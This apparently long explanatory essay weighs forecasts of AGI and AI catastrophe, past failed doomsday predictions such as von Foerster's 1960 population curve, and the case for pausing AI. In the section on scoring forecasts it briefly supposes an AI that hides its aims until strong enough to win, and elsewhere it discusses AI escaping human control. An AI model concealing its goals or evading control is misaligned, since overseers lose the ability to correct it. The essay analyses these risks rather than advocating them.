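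In April 2025 the team's model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland pushed his own median back to 2030 to allow for undiscovered mistakes, and was later glad he had. He made the same kind of adjustment in December 2025 and August 2026, but the next big surprise went the other way, and his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved about three years earlier in under three months. Undiscovered mistakes are a good reason to spread a forecast over more dates, but they don't reliably mean the true date is later.

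METR's estimate could be wrong too. If the true speed-up at Anthropic is 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, then AI's part in it is only about 1.2, which is within what Ryan Greenblatt had already predicted for the year.

Other commentators draw opposite lessons from the same weeks. Naam thinks the forecasts are drifting further from real work, though he grants that the forecasters have often been "stunningly accurate". Zvi argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people should have moved their dates months earlier, since the companies had been describing their pace in public all along. Still, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028.

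### What do other forecasters expect?

Other groups' medians for something like AGI run from 2028 to 2116.

| Forecasters | Asked | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | one system passes four tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | July 2026 | one system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
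| Scott Alexander | June 2026 | AI could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | the same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey of AI researchers | 2023 | unaided machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
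| AI Impacts survey of AI researchers | 2023 | every human occupation can be fully automated | 2116 |

The last two rows come from the same survey, but their dates are 69 years apart. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every job. People may prefer a human priest or judge, but both questions were about what machines could do, and a preference for humans in a few jobs is unlikely to explain so large a gap. A year earlier, the medians for the same two questions were 2060 and 2164.

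The AI Futures Project points to another problem with the 2023 survey. Researchers' answers depended heavily on whether they were asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year when it would reach a given probability. Someone with a settled forecast would answer both consistently. The team concludes that most experts haven't thought much about when AGI will arrive, which seems fair, since people can be good at building AI without having an opinion on the date.

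The Forecasting Research Institute's dates come from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, and they assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the institute published in June 2026, reports the dates along with a median estimate of 80 percent that this will happen. If half of that 80 percent falls before 2050, the experts' overall estimate of the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40 percent. The panel also answered several months before METR's report on Anthropic, and its definition is stricter than Alexander's. The panel does expect slower progress than Alexander, since neither difference seems enough to explain why its median is 16 years later than his.

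Estimates of catastrophe vary even more, partly because the word covers such different events. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But a catastrophe in that study was anything that causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so fraud alone could qualify without killing anyone.

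The Automatic AI Risks Outlook sets a much higher threshold and uses forecasts made by AI systems. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who made forecasting tournaments famous, is one of the people behind it. According to the economist Tim Harford, its AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5 percent.

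These forecasters deserve some respect. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* reports that AI agents are now statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on one standard benchmark, although its author works with a company that sells such forecasts. They have proved themselves on questions such as Ethiopian election results and the Pope's travel plans, which are settled within months and have many precedents, whereas an AI takeover has no precedent.

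AI forecasters also did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. This matters here because whether a pause would lower the risk is a conditional question.

### How good have past forecasts been?

Early predictions of human-level AI were much too optimistic, and two of the field's founders were wrong by decades. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation.

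In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which is soon enough to interest people but late enough that few will remember to check it. Experts' dates looked much like everyone else's.

Some forecasters did better by estimating how much computing the human brain does and when machines would match it. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and in 1999 he revised this to 2040. Since 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted 2029, and since 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given even odds by 2028. The AI Futures Project considers this record surprisingly good. But Moravec's first date was wrong, and nobody can yet confirm the others, which look good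 mainly to people who already expect AGI around 2030.

Recent errors have mostly gone the other way, underestimating AI progress. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems did so in July 2025. Superforecasters, who have the best general record of prediction, had given that a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

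People who follow AI professionally have also underestimated its progress. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher reports having expected models' time horizons on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as METR's. They turned out to be about 20 times as long. Tom Davidson's model of AI progress gave 2040 for AGI when he built it, and gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on computing power and algorithms.

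So there is no simple way to correct forecasts from the record. Someone who learned from Simon and Minsky to add 20 years to every prediction would have done badly on the Olympiad. The underestimates of AI progress all involve skills that are easy to test. They are good evidence that a panel's date for AGI may be too late, but weaker evidence about its estimate of catastrophe, which also depends on whether people can keep control.

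### Do these probabilities say anything about the world?

Harford and Véliz both doubt estimates of the chance of doom. Harford asks what a sensible estimate would look like. Véliz takes the spread of the estimates as a sign that they contain little information about the world, and told The Irish Times that what people want influences what they predict.

Some of the spread in the forecasts comes from careless comparison. The 0.38 percent chance of extinction by 2100 that Véliz prefers is the superforecasters' median from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The experts' median was about 3 percent, which is the figure IDM gives for the same tournament. The Irish Times describes the tournament's forecasters as 89 superforecasters and other experts, but *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* (2026) counts 80 superforecasters and a further 89 experts.

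A later experiment removed most of these confusions, but the forecasters still disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22people, some worried about AI and some sceptical, who worked together on a single question, the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group said 20 percent and the sceptics 0.12 percent, and neither group moved much towards the other. These estimates differ by a factor of about 170, so at least one must be badly wrong. Véliz's point applies here, since a reader learns more from these numbers about the two groups than about AI.

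The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that people trust probabilities because most of the ones they meet, such as weather forecasts, come from a tested method, and that estimates of extinction don't. They write that if they announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would act on it without seeing their evidence. They add that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, and that a probability alone isn't enough.

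They object to this particular kind of forecast, not to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, and they think it's generally good to put numbers on forecasts.

The usual reply is that a rough estimate is better than an unstated one. Ministers who do nothing about AI in effect assume the risk is low, and those who ban it assume the risk is high. Unless they state their estimate, nobody can ask how they reached it. Describing the risk only in words can also hide disagreement, because one person may use "serious risk" to mean 1 percent and another 50 percent.

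This reply is convincing for milestones. The AI Futures Project had written down a probability of under 4 percent, so everyone could see three months later that its model had failed. If it had written only that AI would soon speed up research considerably, it could have claimed success.

The reply is weaker for extinction. Stating numbers shows that two people disagree, but there may be no way to find out who is right, and a number can seem more solid than the guess behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor are right to ask for reasons, but leaving out the number wouldn't provide them, and someone who says only that the danger is "remote" should give reasons too.

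Another of Harford's objections applies even to accurate forecasts. He retells a story about a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to what kind of machine would supply it. Much of the demand went to laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the correct date for the Superhuman AI Researcher still wouldn't know whether the company that builds it can keep it under control.

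### Why can't anyone score a forecast of extinction?

Forecasters normally check their accuracy with a score such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A lower score is better.

Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 10 percent each year, and Anna forecasts 10 percent while Ben forecasts 0.1 percent. If one disaster happens in ten years, Anna's scores add up to 0.90 and Ben's to almost 1.00. Lower scores are better, so Anna correctly ranks ahead of Ben.

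If the disaster is human extinction, Anna scores 0.01 and Ben scores 0.000001 in any year that people survive. In the year that they don't, nobody is left to compare scores. Ben therefore wins every comparison that anyone makes, even though Anna was right about the risk. Humanity's survival so far can't show by itself that the low estimates were better.

Forecasts of smaller harms avoid this problem because people would survive to check them. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook has questions on losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes similar questions for its panel, including how much will be lost to cybercrime and when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model.

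Forecasters can then find out whether they are wrong in a consistent direction. If AI causes several disasters that each kill a thousand people in years when they expected none, they have probably underestimated how often it escapes control or how much damage it does, and should reconsider their estimates for larger disasters too. Someone who expects extinction within a few years but sees far fewer accidents than she predicted has reason to doubt her view of the risk.

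This works only to the extent that small and large disasters have the same causes. An AI that hid its aims until it was strong enough to win might cause no small disasters first, so a few years without disasters would be weak evidence against that danger. A bad accident could also frighten governments into taking better precautions, which would lower the risk of a large one even as the record of harm got worse.

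The 22 people in the adversarial collaboration looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most reduce the disagreement between the two groups. They expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow the 20-point gap by about one percentage point.

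## What happens when the date in a warning passes?

Anyone who names a year for an AI catastrophe may have to explain herself if the year passes without one. Many people have been in that position. One of the best-documented scientific cases ended on Friday 13 November 2026, eight days after METR published its report on Anthropic.

### A curve that ended on a Friday

The date came from a paper in *Science*. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, dating from the time of Christ almost to their own day.

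A population grows exponentially if each person adds, on average, the same number of new people every year. It doubles at regular intervals and never becomes infinite. Biologists often expect growth to slow as a population gets crowded, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his co-authors thought people were different because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger population would be better at overcoming hazards, so its growth rate would rise with its numbers.

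Their best fit was:

N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until 2026.87, so it doubles each time the remaining time halves. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, this implies a doubling about every 30 years in 1960, every five years by 2016, and every six months by the end of 2025. At 2026.87 the formula divides by zero and the predicted population becomes infinite.

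The exact day comes from the decimals in a date fitted by least squares, a method that chooses the curve with the smallest total of squared distances from the data. It gives a decimal number however rough the data are. Here, 0.87 of a year is about 318 days, which falls in mid-November. Two decimal places can't narrow the date further than 12 to 16 November. The 13th was von Foerster's birthday, and Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calling the choice of day a joke.

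The paper gives an error margin of 5.5 years either way, so the fit pointed to some time between 2021 and 2032. If that margin is one standard error, even someone who trusted the curve completely should have given 13 November 2026 only about a one in 5,000 chance.

The fit looked strong, with a typical gap of about 7 percent between the curve and the population estimates. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that their formula could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years using the evidence available in Charlemagne's time, 110 years in Elizabeth I's and 30 years in Napoleon's. They put the error in their own date at about ten years.

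The most extreme extrapolation of AI progress, in which each two years' worth takes half as long as the one before, has the same mathematical shape. Such a curve can fit the past very well, but progress must depart from it before the date when it becomes infinite, and the fit doesn't show what will cause that or when it will happen.

### What changed after 1960

In this case, people began to have fewer children. The table compares the formula's mid-year values with rounded United Nations figures.

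| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1993 | 5.6 billion | 5.6 billion |
| 2010 | 11 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 29 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 2026 | 480 billion | 8.3 billion |

Researchers disagree about when the formula stopped working. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) puts the departure from the curve within a few years of the formula's publication. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the visible divergence to the late 1970s. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy around 1993.

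They may be looking at different things. The formula needed annual growth to keep rising, from 1.6 percent in 1963 to 2.1 percent in 1980 and 3 percent in 1993. Real growth peaked at about 2.3 percent in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), and had fallen to about 1.8 percent by 1980. So growth became too slow for the formula in the 1970s. But the real population had started out above the formula's curve and stayed above it until 1993. Anyone who checked only the totals would have thought the model was doing well for more than a decade after its main assumption had failed.

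Cohen complains that von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The formula didn't, but the paper ends by recommending that people cut the birth rate to about half, so that the average family would have just over two children. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). That is roughly the fall the paper recommended, though there is no sign that the paper caused it.

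One of their readers predicted what was coming better than they did. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern (2026) reports finding a letter in von Foerster's archive from a woman in Nova Scotia who had two teenage daughters and was pregnant again in middle age. She told him that if women could have only the children they wanted, overpopulation would soon be under control. Von Foerster replied that he agreed with everything she said.

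It isn't clear how seriously von Foerster meant the date. MacEachern considers whether the paper was a warning, a satire or a mathematical trick, and can't fully decide, partly because von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, always stayed in character. He once sent *Science* a withering reply to a critical letter, learned at the last minute that the letter was a joke, and had to rewrite his reply. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, thinks the paper was tongue-in-cheek and that its authors never expected a doomsday in 2026.

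DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, calls the estimate "dead wrong". The date was wrong, but the forecast was conditional. According to the 1960 paper's subtitle, the population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has for two thousand years. The population didn't keep growing that way, but hardly anyone who repeats the date mentions the condition.

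Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, has already refitted the curve with modern data and moved its breakdown to 2030. Because the population has been bending away from the curve since about 2000, Yakovenko expects a peak in 2030 instead, at about 8.23 billion people. The United Nations already counts around 8.3 billion and doesn't expect a peak until the 2080s. Yakovenko uses World Bank figures, which run slightly lower, but even those leave very little room for growth before the forecast peak.

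### Famine by 1975, and 12 years for the climate

William and Paul Paddock, an agronomist and a retired diplomat, put their date in the title of their 1967 book, *Famine 1975!* They wanted the United States to stop sending food to countries they thought it could not save, including India. A year later the biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s.

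There were famines in that decade, including in Bangladesh and Ethiopia, but they killed far fewer people than predicted. New varieties of wheat and rice raised Asian harvests quickly, and India's wheat crop grew by more than half between 1965 and 1970. Ehrlich could not credit his own warning for this, because he had written that the deaths would come in spite of any crash programme. The Paddocks' certainty could have done direct harm. If the US government had taken their advice, it would have cut off food to India when the country was about to grow much more of its own.

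The claim that the world had 12 years to save the climate grew out of a much more modest finding by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific body on the subject. In October 2018 an IPCC report found that limiting global warming to 1.5°C would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45 percent from their 2010 level by 2030, 12 years away. Newspapers reported this as 12 years to prevent a catastrophe. In January 2019 the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said the world would end in 12 years if nobody acted, though she later mocked people who took her literally.

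This was event substitution, because the IPCC had described a route to a chosen target and 2030 was a point on that route. Climate damage gets worse with every fraction of a degree, so missing the target would be a reason to cut emissions faster, not to give up as if it were too late. Whether AI has a real point of no return is a separate question, but a campaigner who uses the climate deadline as a model is relying on a misreading of the IPCC.

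### When people act on the warning

Researchers met in Vienna on 13 November 2026 to mark von Foerster's doomsday. According to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong*, they debated whether warnings of catastrophe help prevent it or make matters worse, and there are examples of both.

The ozone layer is the clearest success. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to restrict the gases in 1987. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world without those restrictions, in which 17 percent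 of the ozone was gone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065.

The year 2000 computer problem is harder to judge. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many systems would have read 2000 as 1900. The research firm Gartner estimated that the world would spend $300 billion to $600 billion on repairs. Only minor faults occurred, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy and Russia did much less to prepare and also had few problems. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that suppliers had already fixed for other customers. Both sides may be partly right, since the problem could have been real even if the world spent too much on fixing it.

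A warning can also cause a disaster. In 1856 the Xhosa prophet Nongqawuse, who appears in Shendruk's collection of predictions, foretold a day when the dead would rise and the sea would swallow the European colonists. To prepare for it, her followers killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, and tens of thousands of people starved.

If people act on a warning and prevent the harm, the date passes without it, just as it would if there had never been any danger. Anyone whose prediction fails can therefore claim that the warning worked. Testing that claim requires evidence beyond the absence of harm. There is plenty for the ozone layer, because chemists understand the reaction that destroys ozone and could measure the gases responsible declining after the restrictions. To make the same claim for von Foerster's paper, one would have to show that it had influenced how many children people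 had.

For AI, good evidence would be a record of what a company planned before the warning and what it did afterwards. Outsiders have no such record for Anthropic's six-week delay.

### Do earlier failures show that this warning will fail?

Shendruk collected about 280 dated predictions of doomsday, none of which came true, and says the list is probably far from complete. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, adds one success and one failure to the record. With 280 failures, it gives the next prediction about a 0.35 percent chance of coming true.

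That number depends on treating all the predictions alike. In most of them God is the destroyer, and a preacher's failure to calculate a date from scripture has no bearing on whether AI can automate research. A class limited to scientists' warnings about particular technologies would be much smaller and would include the warning about CFCs. Another class could be fears of new weapons after the First World War, which Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* describes. Some writers of that period correctly foresaw the bombing of cities, but civilisation survived. Buck Shlegeris's comparison with the colonisation of the Americas suggests a third class, encounters between societies of very unequal power, which has a much more frightening record.

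No fact about AI makes one of these the correct reference class. People tend to choose one because they already think AI is like religion, CFCs, or an invading army, so the base rate they get reflects that belief. Even Palladium, which sees a common pattern in how these fears spread, says that each prediction has its own reasoning and that people should evaluate each one separately.

Every prediction on the list failed, but that can't by itself show that extinction is unlikely, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction.

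This defence works only for extinction. If famine had killed hundreds of millions of people in the 1970s, historians would have recorded that Ehrlich was right. Many predictions of survivable disasters have failed, and those failures do count against the people who made them. *Apocalypse Now? Communicating extreme forecasts* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) collected 79 dated forecasts of climate apocalypse going back to 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of the dates had passed without the predicted event, and 43 percent of the 79 forecasts had mentioned no uncertainty.

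People evidently predict dates for the end of the world whether or not it is near, so a dated warning is very weak evidence on its own. It is reasonable to start out doubting any particular year, including one for AI, but that doubt can't replace examining the evidence for the danger itself. For example, early predictions of human-level AI were wrong by decades, yet AI later won gold medals in mathematics.

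### What do false alarms do to trust?

Tornado warnings offer some of the best evidence about the effects of false alarms, because forecasters issue many warnings and roughly three in four were false alarms between 1986 and 2004. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared deaths and injuries from American tornadoes in those years with the share of false alarms in the same area. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12 to 29 percent more people than an otherwise similar one elsewhere. Presumably people who had experienced many false alarms were slower to take shelter, although Simmons and Sutter did not observe what people did.

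LeClerc and Joslyn tested the idea in a laboratory for *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). Over many simulated nights, participants decided whether to pay for salt on a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. A computer gave them advice, with a rate of false alarms that differed between groups. Very high and very low rates both led to worse decisions, the low ones probably because a system that rarely gives a false alarm also misses some real frosts. Lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of frost to the advice made people more likely to follow it and better at deciding.

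These results apply only partly to AI. People near tornadoes hear many warnings from one source and soon learn how each one ended, whereas a superintelligence can take over at most once. But the public may treat everyone who warns about AI as one source, so a forecaster who had always said 2035 could lose some of her audience when someone else's prediction of 2027 fails. The benefit of stating a probability seems more likely to apply to AI, since a probability helps people make a single decision as well as a series of them.

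Experiments give only limited support to many campaigners' fear that admitting uncertainty will make people ignore them. In 11 studies with 4,806 people, Gaertig and Simmons (2018, *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*) asked participants to predict events such as the results of sports matches after receiving advice. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but they did not mind advisers who gave a probability or a range. When they had to choose between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain.

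Van der Bles and colleagues found something similar in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In their five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, 5,780 people read figures on subjects such as unemployment, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Stating the uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when it was expressed in words instead of numbers. Neither set of experiments tested warnings that everyone the reader knew might die. But both tested how people react to a single statement, so the results can't be dismissed just because a catastrophe happens only once.

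Misplaced certainty damages credibility once people discover the error. Tenney and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, had participants judge witnesses in imaginary trials. Confident witnesses were more believable at first. But when witnesses turned out to be wrong about a detail, those who had been sure of it lost more credibility than those who had been hesitant, and could end up less believable.

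The participants' reaction makes sense. Suppose a reader is 70 percent sure that a forecaster understands AI. If she does, the reader would accept her probability for the event, and if she doesn't, the reader would give it a 5 percent chance of happening by her date. The date passes without the event. If she had given it a 30 percent chance, the reader's trust in her should fall only from 70 to 63 percent. If she had said 95 percent, it should fall to 11 percent.

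### Agreeing in advance what a quiet 2028 would mean

People who believed a warning may react differently from the public. The classic account is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which Leon Festinger and two colleagues described a small American group that expected a flood in December 1954 and rescue by flying saucers. According to the book, when neither came, the believers became more committed and began looking for converts.

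Thomas Kelly disputes this in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), using newly available papers from Festinger's archive. According to Kelly, the group had looked for converts well before the date and fell apart soon after it, and the researchers had interfered in the events they described. If Kelly is right, the book is no evidence that people who worry about AI will cling to their beliefs after a missed date. They might, but that would need to be studied directly.

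In mid-2025 Valentine, a long-standing member of the online community where many of the fears about AI took shape, published *Consider chilling out in 2028*. The post asks the community to stop and seriously reconsider its focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 feels much as it did when the post appeared. Valentine compares this to a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell if a price falls to a set level. The investor decides while calm because she may not decide well later.

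Valentine grants that the danger from AI is real, but suspects that the community's tone comes partly from personal distress. If so, things would always seem to be getting worse whatever AI was doing, like a Shepard tone, a looped sound that seems to rise forever. Frightening people into action has also been the main strategy for about two decades, with unclear results and much exhaustion. Valentine foresees that if *AI 2027* turns out wrong, its defenders could say that the scenario changed the future by becoming famous. People should therefore agree beforehand on what evidence would count for and against that explanation.

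One commenter objected that most people he knew with short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so they would expect a quiet 2028 anyway. One of the people behind *AI 2027* gave even odds by the end of 2028, so a quiet January would be unsurprising on that view too. Another commenter pointed out that a delay is very little evidence of how dangerous superintelligence will be when it arrives.

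They are right about the date, but the proposal has a bigger weakness. Valentine admits to not knowing how to define "basically like it does today". By any measure of what AI can do, 2028 is already very unlikely to look like mid-2025, so the order will probably never take effect. The suspicion about distress would then go untested, because people can be distressed about something that is also getting worse.

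Some of the replies suggest better tests. One commenter would be very encouraged if algorithms improved more slowly despite wide use of capable coding AI, because recursive self-improvement might then be slow too. Researchers can measure the pace of algorithmic improvement, at least roughly. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, the evidence so far points away from a slowdown.

### One warning, rewritten

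A forecaster also needs a rule for when her own dates pass. The invented forecast near the beginning gave AI research a 30 percent chance of running without people by the end of 2028, and a 15 percent chance of reaching that point in 2029. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, the remaining probabilities must be rescaled to add up to 100 percent, which raises the figure for 2029 from 15 to 21 percent. The arithmetic is correct, but a forecaster who does only this can move her date back every year without ever admitting a mistake. She should also decide which observations would make her doubt the forecast itself.

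One of the invented statements that went with that forecast was: "If the world has not paused AI by the end of 2028, it will be too late." With the same forecast behind it, and an equally invented figure for the loss of control, it could become:

> I think there is a 30 percent chance that at least one leading company's AI research will run without people by the end of 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development. If that happens, I think there is a 20 percent chance that people will permanently lose control of AI within three years. I want governments to be able to enforce a pause by the middle of 2028. I will publish a review in January 2029. If people still choose the research directions and progress is no faster than in 2026, I will halve the odds I would otherwise give for 2029 and 2030. If a government or company has deliberately slowed AI, I will count the forecast as untested.

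The two percentages multiply to 6 percent, so a critic can see how much danger the speaker is claiming by this route and dispute either number. A slow 2028 would cut her odds for 2029 and 2030 from 39 percent to about 19 percent. If governments agree to a pause, she can't cite the quiet years that follow as proof that she was right.

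## Does a pause need a known date to be justified?

A government can have good reason to pause AI without knowing when a catastrophe would happen. But it needs a rough idea of the date if it can pause only briefly or only once. Some campaigners who name a year use it to decide when to act, while others think further work on dates is mostly a distraction.

### The 10 percent rule

Colbourn's January 2026 post sets the deadline at the date by which a forecast gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving, instead of the median date. The forecasts he used have problems, but the rule works with any forecast.

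Anyone who prepares for the median date accepts an even chance of being too late. People rarely accept those odds with other deadlines. A traveller who isn't sure how long the drive to the airport will take, for example, allows extra time. In the invented forecast near the beginning, AI research has a 10 percent chance of running without people by the end of 2027, and the median is 2030. Colbourn's rule would set the deadline at the end of 2027, although the forecaster thinks AI research will very likely still need people then.

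So a person can follow the rule, tell governments to act by the end of 2027, and still expect to reach 2028 without a catastrophe. Colbourn sounds very sure of the danger, which he calls an emergency, but less sure of the year. He notes that other forecasts would move his 10 percent date from 2026 to 2027, and thinks this makes the problem only slightly less urgent. In *AGI x-risk timelines*, an earlier version of the post, Colbourn (2022) told a critic that a chance of 6 or 7 percent would hardly change what he did.

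Whether 10 percent is the right figure depends on what happens after AGI arrives. The 2022 post cites a survey of people working on AI risk, whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI that doesn't do what people intended was 30 percent. If AGI leads to catastrophe 30 percent of the time, waiting until the 10 percent date carries a risk of about 3 percent, and waiting until the median date carries a risk of 15 percent. A commenter on the 2026 post doubted that the chance of catastrophe after AGI is above 10 percent. If the commenter is right, the two risks are at most 1 and 5 percent, and a later deadline might be reasonable.

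PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* cites a stricter rule from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which is that when the deadline is uncertain, people should do whatever would be best if the shortest deadline were the true one. Taken literally, this ignores how unlikely the shortest deadline is. Someone who saw a one in a million chance that the deadline is tomorrow would have to follow the best plan for tomorrow, even if that plan would be useless for every later date.

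### Do better forecasts change anything?

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks most new forecasts shouldn't change what anyone does. In her view, the risk has been too high and too close for years, and a plan that needs revising after every forecast is too fragile. She has seen people abandon projects that would have peaked in 2029 for faster but worse ones, as if work unfinished by the median forecast date had no value.

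One critic replied that most of the people who will make the important decisions don't yet believe that very powerful AI could arrive within a decade. Forecasts backed by evidence have helped persuade some of them, including people in governments. Elmore answered that forecasts also frighten newcomers and lead people to quibble about the numbers. Both may be right, since a forecast can help win support for a policy without affecting which policy is best.

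Elmore proposes an indefinite pause that ends when it is safe to continue. Her proposal therefore depends less on the date than most do, and her argument works less well for a six-month pause.

Yudkowsky and Soares also want governments to act without a date, because they find the outcome much easier to predict than its timing. As an example of how far forecasts can move, they note on *If Anyone Builds It* that the Metaculus estimate for the first "truly general AI" went from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 a year later and 2033 a year after that. They see a strong chance that nobody will know the date until it is too late for governments to act, so a government that insists on knowing it first would probably wait too long.

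Their argument depends on being nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone. A reader who gives that a 5 percent chance can agree that the date is unknowable and still wonder whether a pause is worth the trouble.

### How likely must a catastrophe be?

One way to answer her is to compare expected losses. A pause is worth its cost when

p × s × L > C

Suppose a pause would cost 1 percent as much as a catastrophe and remove half the risk of one. It would break even if the probability of catastrophe without a pause were 2 percent, because halving that risk would reduce it by 1 percentage point.

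These figures are only an illustration, and the result changes a lot with them. The table gives the break-even probability for other combinations.

| Cost of the pause, as a share of the loss | Removes 10% of the risk | Removes 50% | Removes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10% | 2% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 50% | 10% | 5.6% |
| 10% | 100% | 20% | 11% |

If the break-even risk is 2 percent, the experts' median estimate of 3 percent for extinction by 2100 in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament would justify the pause, but the superforecasters' 0.38 percent would not. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent within 30 years, reported in The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, is five to ten times the break-even figure. If the harm from a pause were only 0.1 percent of the loss and the pause removed half the risk, a superforecaster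 could favour it. If the harm were 10 percent of the loss and the pause removed 90 percent of the risk, Hinton might be undecided.

How much a pause would reduce the risk gets much less attention than the probability of catastrophe, and a pause could leave the risk unchanged or increase it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good, for example by pushing the work towards less careful developers or into secret military projects. Even a very high probability of catastrophe would not justify a pause that made catastrophe more likely.

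The formula contains no date, but timing affects the result through s, because a pause at the wrong moment may remove very little of the risk.

### When a pause can be used only once

Scott Alexander describes a "surgical pause" in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. If the world is going to pause for six months, the best time is probably just before AI becomes dangerous, because researchers learn more about alignment when they have more advanced AI to experiment on. A long pause is risky because it lets less careful developers catch up.

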